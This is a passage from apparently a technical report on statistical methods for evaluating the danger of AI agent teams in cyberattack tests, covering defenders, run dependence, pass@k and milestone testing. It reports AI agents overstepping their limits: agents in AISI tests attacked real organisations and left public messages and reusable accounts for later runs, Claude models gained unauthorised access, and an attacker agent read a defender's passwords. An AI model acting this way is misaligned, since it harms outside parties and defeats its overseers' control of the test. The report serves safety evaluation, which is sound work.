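Qi and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how much coordination would help in a full intrusion. They may be right if specialists are useful in long intrusions. But they did not test against adaptive defenders, who may find a larger team easier to catch.

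Wu and colleagues run each of their 240 tasks in three versions to separate poor teamwork from a lack of skill. The model works alone with all the facts, then in a normal team, and then with a difficult teammate, for example one who withholds a key fact. Only tasks that the model solves alone count toward its score. All 18 models scored 20 to 47 points lower with the difficult teammate than in the normal team. Models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, so replacing one model in a team with an equally capable one could change p noticeably.

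A danger evaluation can borrow the three versions but shouldn't borrow the scoring rule, because the rule would exclude tasks that a team can do but none of its members can do alone. Single-agent tests already miss those tasks.

### Adding a defender

A defender that responds during the run can change the result far more than the team's organisation does. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cyber ranges, practice networks for simulated attacks.

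The first runs had no defender and compared three kinds of attacker on a range with 15 machines: a single agent, a lead agent with helpers that worked in parallel without contact, and a team that could exchange messages. The lead agent decided how many helpers to create. Each kind of attacker used Claude Opus 4.6 for about eight hours and legitimately captured 14 of 27 flags (hidden markers that prove access). The communicating team had reached 19, but it had looked up published solutions for some of them.

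These are best results, not averages, so they don't show how often each kind of attacker would do as well. Technical failures made repeated runs difficult. Of ten single-agent runs with the older Claude Opus 4.5, eight ended early because of lost connections or stalled tools. An evaluator needs to decide in advance how to count such runs. Counting them as failures makes the agents look weaker than they are, while dropping them all could hide cases where the agents themselves caused the run to stop.

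Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added AI agents as defenders. Their headline result is that attacker success fell from 100% to between 0 and 55%. Some of their own results fall outside that range:

| Network | No defender | Weakest defence tested | Strongest defence tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
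| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Two-organisation network | 16 machines | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The 16 machines include some outside the original 15. On the networks with 6 and 30 machines, the weakest defence protected a single machine. On the company network, the weakest defender was a small model, alias2-mini, which locked itself out after four hours. The 55% appears to come from comparing 6 machines with 11, so it's a share of the machines the attackers took without a defender, not of all the machines on the network.

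The larger problem is that there were too few runs. Each defender model had one session on the company network and one on the two-organisation network. For the networks with 6 and 30 machines, the paper gives one result per condition and doesn't state the number of repeats. In another session on the company network, with no defender, the attackers also took 6 of 13 machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The attack took 12 hours with a defender instead of 4 without one, so the defender may well have helped, but one session isn't enough to separate its effect from ordinary variation. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the variation between runs calls for statistical evaluation.

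The time allowed also differed. Without a defender, the attackers needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the two-organisation network. The defended sessions ended after about five and seven hours, when the attackers had stopped making progress. Two of the undefended sessions, of about four and ten hours, gained only three machines. The drop to zero in the defended sessions was therefore real, but smaller than a comparison with 16 machines suggests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the zero against alias2-mini mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

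On the 30-machine network, the strongest defences worked by making every server unreachable. A company that did this would stop the attack but also shut down its own business, so the opponent policy has to account for how much each response would harm the defender.

The people who produced the results also have a commercial interest in them. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells security agents as a service, and several others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company network and the two-organisation network. The paper recommends ranges with AI defenders and presents alias2-mini, which carries the Alias name, as a competent defender for organisations that can't send data to outside companies. But it also describes that model's failures in detail.

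Even hundreds of sessions would have tested only the defenders that the researchers chose, so the results can't establish the attackers' guaranteed probability of success, which depends on the defender they do worst against. On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the users' passwords but left factory passwords on its monitoring system, which the attackers used to recover the new passwords. A defender that avoided this mistake might have kept the attackers out.

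The attackers weren't at their best either. They set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, and a quieter team might do better against the same defence. The defenders on the company network and the two-organisation network also had a 30-minute head start and full administrative access. An evaluator who wants a figure closer to the worst case should test several kinds of defender, including one that has studied the team's earlier runs. The results should be reported separately, because an average would hide how the team does against strong defenders.

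### When runs affect each other

Agents can get information that the evaluator thought they couldn't reach. In one defended session, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the attacker and defender on the same machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included administrative passwords. The run therefore measured an attacker with inside information. The researchers then moved the two sides to separate machines.

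Information can also pass from one run to the next. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, using one agent per run. Agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

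One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these, and Business Standard reported that they also reused login details. The evaluators had set up separate single-agent runs, but some agents were in effect working as a team across runs. Restoring the test network couldn't have prevented this, because the agents had left the material on a public website.

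AISI listed 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Reporting a 21% rate for Mythos 5 would be misleading because AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, so the nine runs aren't independent pieces of evidence. Conditions also differed between runs. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its permitted scope.

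AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do without those limits. It now plans tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These steps also improve the measurements, but a test with no internet access would understate what a real attacker could do. One compromise is to give each run a private copy of the outside tools it needs and delete the copy afterwards.

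Telling agents that they have no outside access doesn't guarantee that they have none. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, so an evaluator who checked only a small sample of logs would almost certainly have missed them.

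Information left over from earlier runs can distort a success rate in either direction. Suppose a team fails nine times, succeeds on the tenth run and leaves a working password behind, then uses that password to succeed in the next ten runs. Its measured success rate is 11 of 20, or 55%, although it succeeded in only one of the ten runs it began without help. Conversely, a defender that remembers earlier attacks can make a capable team look weak. To limit these effects, the evaluator can reset every place where either side can store information, including online accounts, and run the different conditions in random order. If the success rate still jumps halfway through the record, the evaluator has reason to look for leftover information.

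In a real campaign, though, attackers keep the passwords they steal and defenders learn from what they see. To include these effects, the evaluator can run campaigns of, say, ten attempts each, resetting everything between campaigns but nothing between attempts. Each campaign then counts as one trial, so a hundred attempts would yield only ten trials, but those trials would measure the campaign risk directly, without assuming that the attempts are independent.

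## How many runs each definition needs

If all ten of those campaigns fail, the true campaign risk could still be as high as 26%, because a team with that risk would fail ten campaigns in a row about 5% of the time. That 5% is the error level, α, the accepted probability of declaring a dangerous team safe, and it corresponds to 95% confidence. The number of runs needed depends partly on α, but much more on which definition of success the evaluator chooses.

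### When one failure is enough

A single failure shows that the agents' plan isn't guaranteed to work, unless a fault in the test equipment caused the failure. Successes can only set a lower limit on p. A team with success probability p succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n. The evaluator can rule out every p that makes this probability smaller than α, which leaves

p ≥ α^(1/n)

After 12 straight successes, the lower limit on a team's success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. A team that fails more than one run in five could have produced that record. At the same confidence level, it takes 59 straight successes to support a success rate of at least 95%, 299 to support 99% and 2,995 to support 99.9%, and no number of successes can support 100%.

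All-of-K success is a lower standard, but testing it still takes many runs. A month-long campaign needs a 99.65% daily chance of keeping control, and it takes 853 simulated days without a loss to support that figure.

These limits apply only to the defenders in the test. Formal verification can cover every opponent policy, but only in a model of the game.

The evaluator can also search for a defender that beats the team, using each run's result to choose the next defender. This may find a failure much sooner than random testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a statistical method that controls the false-alarm rate even when auditors decide what to test as they go and stop when they like.

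A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a search for rare behaviour can miss it by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. A search can also find cases too rare to matter in practice, but even one such case disproves a guarantee.

### Measuring an average

In n independent runs, the share of successes varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If n is reasonably large, the share falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting that distance equal to an acceptable margin of error, m, and solving for n gives

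n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The number of runs needed is largest at p = 0.5, so an evaluator who has no idea what p is can plan for that case. A margin of ±10 percentage points then takes 97 runs. Halving the margin to ±5 points roughly quadruples the number, to 385.

A margin of 10 percentage points is of little use when success is rare. If p is 1%, an estimate within 10 points of it could be as high as 11%. Estimating p to within half a point, between 0.5% and 1.5%, takes about 1,520 runs.

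The formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For the 3-of-10 record, it gives an interval from about 2% to 58%. For a record of 0 in 10, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the team can never succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes the same problem when all runs fail or all succeed. The estimated error is then zero, but the true probability may not be exactly 0 or 1.

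Exact intervals, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoid the approximation. The lower end is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed, and the upper end is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of at most that many. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 6.7% to 65%, the source of the earlier figure of about 7% to 65%. For 0 in 10, it is 0% to 31%. A danger assessment usually needs only the upper limit, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% error on that side, which lowers the limit for 0 in 10 to 26%.

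Repeated runs on the same few networks reveal less about performance on other networks than the same number of runs on different networks would. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* simulates 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for predicting performance on other tasks is 7.3 points. For that purpose, the 400 attempts are about as informative as single attempts at 46 different tasks. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is about tasks outside the sample. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points.

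### Ruling out one success in K attempts

To rule out any-of-K success, the evaluator has to show that p is below p*, the highest success rate that keeps the campaign risk within ε. A team exactly at p* fails one run with probability (1 − ε)^(1/K), so it fails n runs in a row with probability (1 − ε)^(n/K). Setting this equal to α and taking logarithms gives

n = K × ln α / ln(1 − ε)

With K = 100 and ε = α = 5%, the evaluator needs about 5,840 runs that all fail, or 58 for every attempt the attacker has. At $100 a run, the budget in the invented network, those runs would cost about $584,000.

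| Tolerated campaign risk (ε) | Failures per attempt | Runs for K = 10 | Runs for K = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 298 | 2,981 | 29,808 |
| 5% | 58 | 585 | 5,841 |
| 20% | 13 | 135 | 1,343 |
| 50% | 4 | 44 | 433 |

All of these have α = 5%. Lowering α to 1% requires about 50% more runs, whereas lowering ε from 5% to 1% requires five times as many.

If evaluators run the team as many times as the attacker could (n = K) and every run fails, the results rule out only campaign risks above 95%.

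The test also flags many acceptable teams. A team whose success rate is a tenth of the threshold gets through 5,841 runs without a success only 74% of the time. If the evaluator decides in advance to allow one success, the test needs about 9,250 runs, and the same team passes 92% of the time.

Detection can greatly reduce the number of runs the test needs. If each attempt has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, the threshold rises to about 1.05%, and 284 failures are enough no matter how many attempts the attacker has. The evaluator also has to measure the detection rate, because if the true rate is 15%, the test needs 378 failures.

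### What an all-failure record is worth

If all n runs fail, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 300 failures, for example, p is probably below 1%. The shortcut is a little too high for small n, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact limit is 26%. OpenAI's result of 0 in 10 from January 2025 therefore left open a success rate of about one in four.

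*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests that send harmful prompts to a single model. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a harmful answer, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined had at least 299 prompts, but the largest had only 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers across 520 prompts.

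Comparing two systems takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,680 trials of each system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A study of whether a safeguard halves a team's success rate would need a similar number of trials.

Kaur also calculates when a record of only failures is stronger evidence than one observed success (in her tests, one harmful answer). She compares a worrying rate with half that rate. With 520 trials, the record of only failures is stronger evidence if the worrying rate is above 0.133%, and the single success is stronger if the worrying rate is below that.

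Seeing no successes is strong evidence against the worrying rate only if that rate would probably have produced some. If the worrying rate is 1%, we would expect about five successes, so seeing none shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, seeing none shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while seeing one shifts them towards the worrying rate by a factor of 1.5.

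If the worrying rate is 1%, one success in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, because the worrying rate should have produced more successes. A single success favours the worrying rate only if that rate is below about 0.267%. An all-failure record is therefore stronger evidence than a single success that points the other way only when the worrying rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%. Running more trials lowers both limits in proportion.

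None of this matters if the question is whether the team can succeed at all. One verified success shows that it can, and failed runs alone can't rule it out, however many there are.

Fewer trials may be enough if each one is better at exposing danger. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an expert search finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one search that finds nothing cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. With ordinary prompts, and a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 harmless results to cut the odds as much. But if the search also found harm in 85% of acceptable models, even five searches that found nothing would be weaker evidence than the single search in the first case. To measure how often a search finds harm in dangerous models, an evaluator has to try it on a model known to have the capability, and few developers report doing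 so.

### Why pass@k stops at the runs collected

Once a team has succeeded a few times, the evaluator can estimate any-of-K success with Chen and colleagues' pass@k formula, which gives the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs that contain at least one success. Each set is a fair sample of k attempts because it never uses the same run twice. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many evaluations it averages exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the team's chance of success on a single run.

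The formula doesn't work for k greater than n, because ten runs contain no set of eleven. At k = n it is still crude, because it can give only 0% or 100%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends collecting two to four times as many runs as k. If every run fails, the estimate is 0 for every k, so a safety claim has to rest on an upper limit on the chance of success instead.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that, apart from special cases, n runs per task determine the average pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks are tested. For example, if a team attacks each of a million networks once and breaks into 30% of them, evaluators can't tell whether it has a 30% chance on each network or would always break into the same 30%.

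Singh and Singh measured this uncertainty using public records of single models attempting each of many maths or coding problems 10,000 times. They calculated the range of possible values for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given only 16 attempts per problem. Depending on the data set, the highest possible share was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the gap shrank to about 3% on two of the data sets and practically disappeared on another.

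### When runs are not alike

Differences between networks can also make an all-failure test misleading. Suppose a team always breaks into the 5% of company networks that have a certain flaw, and never into the others. An evaluator copies ten randomly chosen networks and runs the team 584 times on each. There is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten has the flaw, in which case all 5,840 runs fail. The evaluator would conclude that p is below 0.051%, although the team's average success rate across all networks is nearly 100 times higher. An attacker who tried 100 different networks would get into at least one 99.4% of the time.

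The 5,840 runs contained only ten independent pieces of evidence, one for each network. One run on each of 59 random networks would have been a better test, with a 95% chance of including the flaw.

An evaluator trying to rule out danger should therefore spread the runs over as many networks as possible. This gives an upper limit on the average p, which is a cautious figure to use in the any-of-K formula.

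Runs can also depend on each other through something less visible than the network, such as a defender setting that stays the same all day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds in 5% of campaigns, two steps that each succeed 5% of the time will both succeed in 5% of campaigns, rather than the 0.25% given by multiplying their chances.

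For weaker dependence, statisticians divide the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 5,840 runs provide about as much information as 1,720 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence itself where it matters.

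*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which evaluators apply the pass@k formula to several test cases for one program as if each were a separate attempt. Counting each machine a team attacked in one run as a separate run would be the same mistake.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators also need to set the stopping rule before the first run. Suppose an evaluator requires 59 failures in a row to rule out p = 5%, but finds a reason to discard any success and start again. A team with p = 5% passes a single series 4.8% of the time, but passes 14% of the time if the evaluator allows up to three series. Stopping at the first success is harmless if the evaluator then reports that the team did not pass.

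Checking a confidence interval after every run causes a similar problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at a sample size chosen in advance. An evaluator who wants to stop early can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value.

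*CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process, which is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. When α is 5%, 1/α is 20.

To test the hypothesis that a team is at or above the 0.051% threshold, the evaluator can start the score at 1 and compare the team with one ten times safer. A failure is slightly more likely for the safer team, so it raises the score by about 0.046%. A success is ten times less likely for the safer team, so it divides the score by ten. The team passes if the score reaches 20, which takes about 6,490 runs without a success, 11% more than the fixed test requires. Each success adds about 4,990 runs. In return, the evaluator can check the score after every run, and one success doesn't end the test.

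*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about p and update it with each result. The updated belief is the same whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping, but it depends on the prior and doesn't by itself limit how often dangerous teams pass. The method can also give wrong results if the evaluator picks tasks in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the test.

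### Forecasting rare successes from fewer runs

Few evaluators can run a team thousands of times, so a reliable forecast from a smaller sample would be useful. Researchers have tested several forecasting methods on single models, mostly with short answers rather than long agent runs.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

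This method would be hard to apply to teams. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, without generating it. An evaluator can't calculate a team's chance of breaking into a network that way, and would need many runs in each situation just to estimate the probabilities the method starts from.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast pass@k. They assume that success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, and they concentrate attempts on the hardest problems. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for an earlier method. But the test favoured their method because the simulated difficulties followed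 a beta distribution, as the method assumes.

The method also beat earlier ones on real data from coding, maths and attempts to get harmful answers. But when Singh and Singh tried this type of forecast on four data sets, it overstated the remaining failures by at least 4.5% to 29% on three of them and understated them at least 85-fold on the fourth. Overstating failures is the more dangerous error here, because it makes a team look safer than it is. The method also assumes that each attempt is a fresh start, so it doesn't suit teams that learn from their failures.

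In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead alter a model's internal activity so that it gives rare harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a success. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

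The same experiments show why single answers are a poor test for rare events. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. Over 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling would probably be much less precise for a team. Its correction multiplies across everything the model writes, so when several agents work for a long time, a few runs could dominate the estimate. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

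A forecast with an error of a factor of ten or more can indicate that a team may be near the threshold, but it can support a safety claim only if the predicted rate is far below the threshold. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on another approach, subset simulation. Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, much as milestone testing does for agents.

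At 95% confidence, the three definitions lead to these tests:

| Definition | What the evaluator tests | Runs needed | What one success shows | What one failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed success | Whether the team's plan works against every opponent | No number is enough; 59 straight successes support p ≥ 95% against the tested opponents | The plan can work | The plan is not guaranteed to work, though a better one might be |
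| Expected success rate | The average share of successes under stated conditions | At most 97 for ±10 points or 385 for ±5 | Little alone; it raises the estimate | Little alone; it lowers the estimate |
| Any-of-K success | Whether p is below p* | About 58 failures per attempt if ε = 5%, or 5,841 for K = 100 | The team can do it, and fails a test that allows no successes | Almost nothing alone |

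## Using milestones when full success is too rare to see

Ruling out one success in 100 attempts takes 5,841 failed runs, which is more than most evaluators can do. Testing a long task in pieces takes fewer runs. A milestone is an intermediate step the agents must complete to reach the full goal. In the invented network there might be four: get into an office computer, find a password for the file server, copy the file, and get it out of the network.

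Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided each task into ordered milestones and started a single agent at each one from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates gives the estimate for the whole task:

P(full success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

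Here k is the number of milestones, and each p is the chance of passing one milestone after passing all those before it.

### Why testing in pieces is cheaper

Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average. In 100 full runs, an evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of those runs stop at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. If the evaluator instead tests each milestone separately 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each, and the standard deviation of the estimated full-task success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

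Milestones save even more tests when every test fails. After 40 failed full runs, the success rate could be as high as 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. Suppose the evaluator instead runs ten tests at each of four milestones and again sees only failures. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time. But to complete the task, it would need to pass all four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.

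By the same arithmetic, five failures at each of four milestones could replace the 5,841 full runs. This cuts the number of tests almost 300-fold but adds no information about complete runs, so the result is valid only if the assumptions behind the multiplication are right.

Shah and colleagues also recommend milestones for tracking gradual improvement, and point out that ethics or cost can rule out testing a whole task. For example, researchers can't ethically let an amateur build a bioweapon to find out whether an AI system helps.

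Gradual improvement at each step can also produce a sudden jump in full success. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 90% of the time completes all of them in about 3% of runs. At 98.4% per step, it completes them in 60%. AISI found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, working alone, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Evaluators can count full successes on a target like that and use milestones for harder ones, such as well-defended networks.

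### Routes the evaluator didn't list

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that single agents completed often enough for a comparison. They ran each task in full 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times, using GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, and each step depended on the one before.

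When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one task out of ten. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the method's estimates were consistently too low.

The product covers only one route to the goal, and the agent might do the steps in another order or skip one. Suppose the agents in the invented network have a 5% chance of finding the server password and a 50% chance of finishing the job once they have it. The product is 2.5%. If they also get the file from an unprotected backup in another 10% of runs, their true success rate is 12.5%, five times the estimate.

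This error makes a danger assessment understate the risk. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, so the error is probably larger on more open-ended tasks. A team may have even more routes to success than a single agent, since its members can try several at once.

Phuong and colleagues used a fallback when an agent couldn't pass a milestone. An expert went through the model's suggested actions, from most to least probable, and picked the first that seemed likely to help. Picking suggestion number i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the top suggestion halved the estimate. An agent whose first suggestion was good ten times in a row would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, although it had needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that this fallback underestimated success on every task, and considered it unreliable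 for safety decisions.

They suggested using better methods from research on rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this field as "still in its infancy" for language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to rare responses, but it searches over prompts, a much simpler problem than a long run by several agents.

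### What a failure erases

Even a correct product covers only one try from start to finish. The risk over a whole campaign also depends on the reset rule, which is how much progress a failure erases. Agents that find the server password but fail to copy the file may be able to try again with the same password, but they have to start over if the defender has changed every password.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this difference in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. An agent has to pass k milestones in order, and checkpoints divide the milestones into segments. Each pass moves the agent forward by one milestone, and each failure sends it back to the start of its current segment. A failure therefore erases all progress if there is only one segment (full reset), and none if every milestone is its own segment.

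The budget, B, counts step attempts rather than whole runs, so a run that passes two milestones and fails at the third uses three step attempts. For the rest of this section, p is the chance of passing one step, not of completing a whole run.

Under full reset, the agent needs k passes in a row. This streak can start at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign, and each streak has probability p^k. Adding these probabilities gives a campaign risk of at most (B − k + 1) × p^k, which is about B·p^k when B is large and success is rare.

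If failures erase nothing, the k passes can come at any time. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which k of the B attempts they are, and each choice again has probability p^k. The campaign risk is therefore about (Bp)^k/k!, as long as Bp is small. With four milestones, the reset rules compare as follows:

| Reset rule | What the agent needs | Approximate campaign risk | Effect of doubling B | Risk at p = 1%, B = 100 |
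| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reset | Four passes in a row | B·p^4 | 2 times the risk | 0.0001% |
| Checkpoint after the second milestone | Two passes in a row, twice | B²·p^4/2 | 4 times | 0.005% |
| Nothing erased | Any four passes | (Bp)^4/24 | 16 times | 1.8% |

(The 1.8% is exact. The approximation gives 4.2%, because Bp is 1 here and so not small.)

The reset rule also determines where to test. At p = 1%, an agent needs about 100 attempts to get through a segment with one milestone, but about a million for a segment with three. If the attacker can make 10,000 attempts, the short segment is hardly an obstacle, so an evaluator learns almost nothing about the campaign by testing it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when success is rare, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the segments that still hold the agent back.

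### Ten failures at each of four steps

They apply the model to published results from Phuong and colleagues, who tested two AI models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each working alone on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both failed all ten unguided tests at every milestone. Using Bayesian statistics, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds. They made no claim about repeated attempts.

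Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many step attempts the record allows if campaign risk must stay at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase no progress, the answer is 10. Under full reset, a short calculation from the 0.006% limit on four passes in a row gives 169. The four steps need not be equally hard, so a computer search checked every combination of step probabilities that fits the record and raised the answer to 185.

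The gap between 10 and 185 matters for safety. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each step is consistent with the record. Given 185 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of finishing under full reset, but a more than 99.9% chance if it keeps its progress. Someone who took the 40 failures as proof of safety without checking the reset rule could mistake an agent that is almost certain to succeed for a safe one.

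More testing widens the gap. The full-reset figures below come from the short calculation, without the computer search:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered under full reset | Attempts covered if nothing is erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The last row shows how a safety report could overstate its coverage. By dividing a task into six milestones instead of four, an evaluator can appear to cover over 1,000 times as many attempts under full reset, with only 20 extra tests. This is legitimate only if the agent must pass all six in order and loses all its progress when it fails. If the agent could skip two of the milestones, the tests don't provide the extra coverage.

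Ruling out success in a long campaign takes far more testing if agents keep their progress. For a campaign with four milestones and a million step attempts, and a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures in a row if a failed step erases all progress, and about 16 million if nothing is erased. In both cases, a single success means the test supports no safety claim.

### When a team keeps its progress

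Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't discuss teams, so applying their model to teams is an inference. This matters because teams can keep progress in ways that a single agent can't.

One is shared memory. If an agent writes the server password in the team's notes file and then crashes, another agent can still use it. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how shared records let agents reuse earlier work. Another is surviving teammates. If the defender throws one agent off the network, the other three may still have their own access.

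But a team can also lose progress in a way that a single agent can't, because one careless member can expose everyone. If the defender responds to one alarm by changing every password, all four agents go back to the start. (If the alarm ends the campaign, there is no next attempt to reset.)

Suppose the team faces four milestones, with a 5% chance of passing a step on each attempt and 100 step attempts in total. Its chance of finishing depends on what happens after a failure:

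| What a failure does | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- |
| Every failure sends the whole team back to the start | 0.06% |
| The defender notices one failure in five, and only those send the team back | about 3% |
| Failures erase nothing, but each agent works alone with 25 attempts | 13% |
| Failures erase nothing, and the agents take turns and share all progress | 74% |

The agents are equally skilled in all four rows. Sharing progress raises their chance of success from 13% to 74%, but the milestone tests would give the same results either way, because each test starts from a prepared state and ends after one step.

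The reset rule therefore depends on the team, its tools and its defender, so the evaluator has to measure it. Published research is little help here. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run continuously, counted 27 that deal with recovery, none of which reports how often recovery succeeds or how much the agent loses.

Developers can also change the rule. The multi-agent system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) saves the complete state of all its agents after each phase of work, so a user can resume days or weeks later. An attacker could add the same feature to a team that an evaluator had tested without it.

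Progress can pass between agents that were never on the same team. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observed one AI model using what a different model had already achieved on a target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents may be able to exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

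However, saved progress isn't always usable. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically perfect saved state can contain a plan based on outdated assumptions. For example, a password in the notes file is useless after the defender has changed it, and a team that keeps trying it may be worse off than one that started over.

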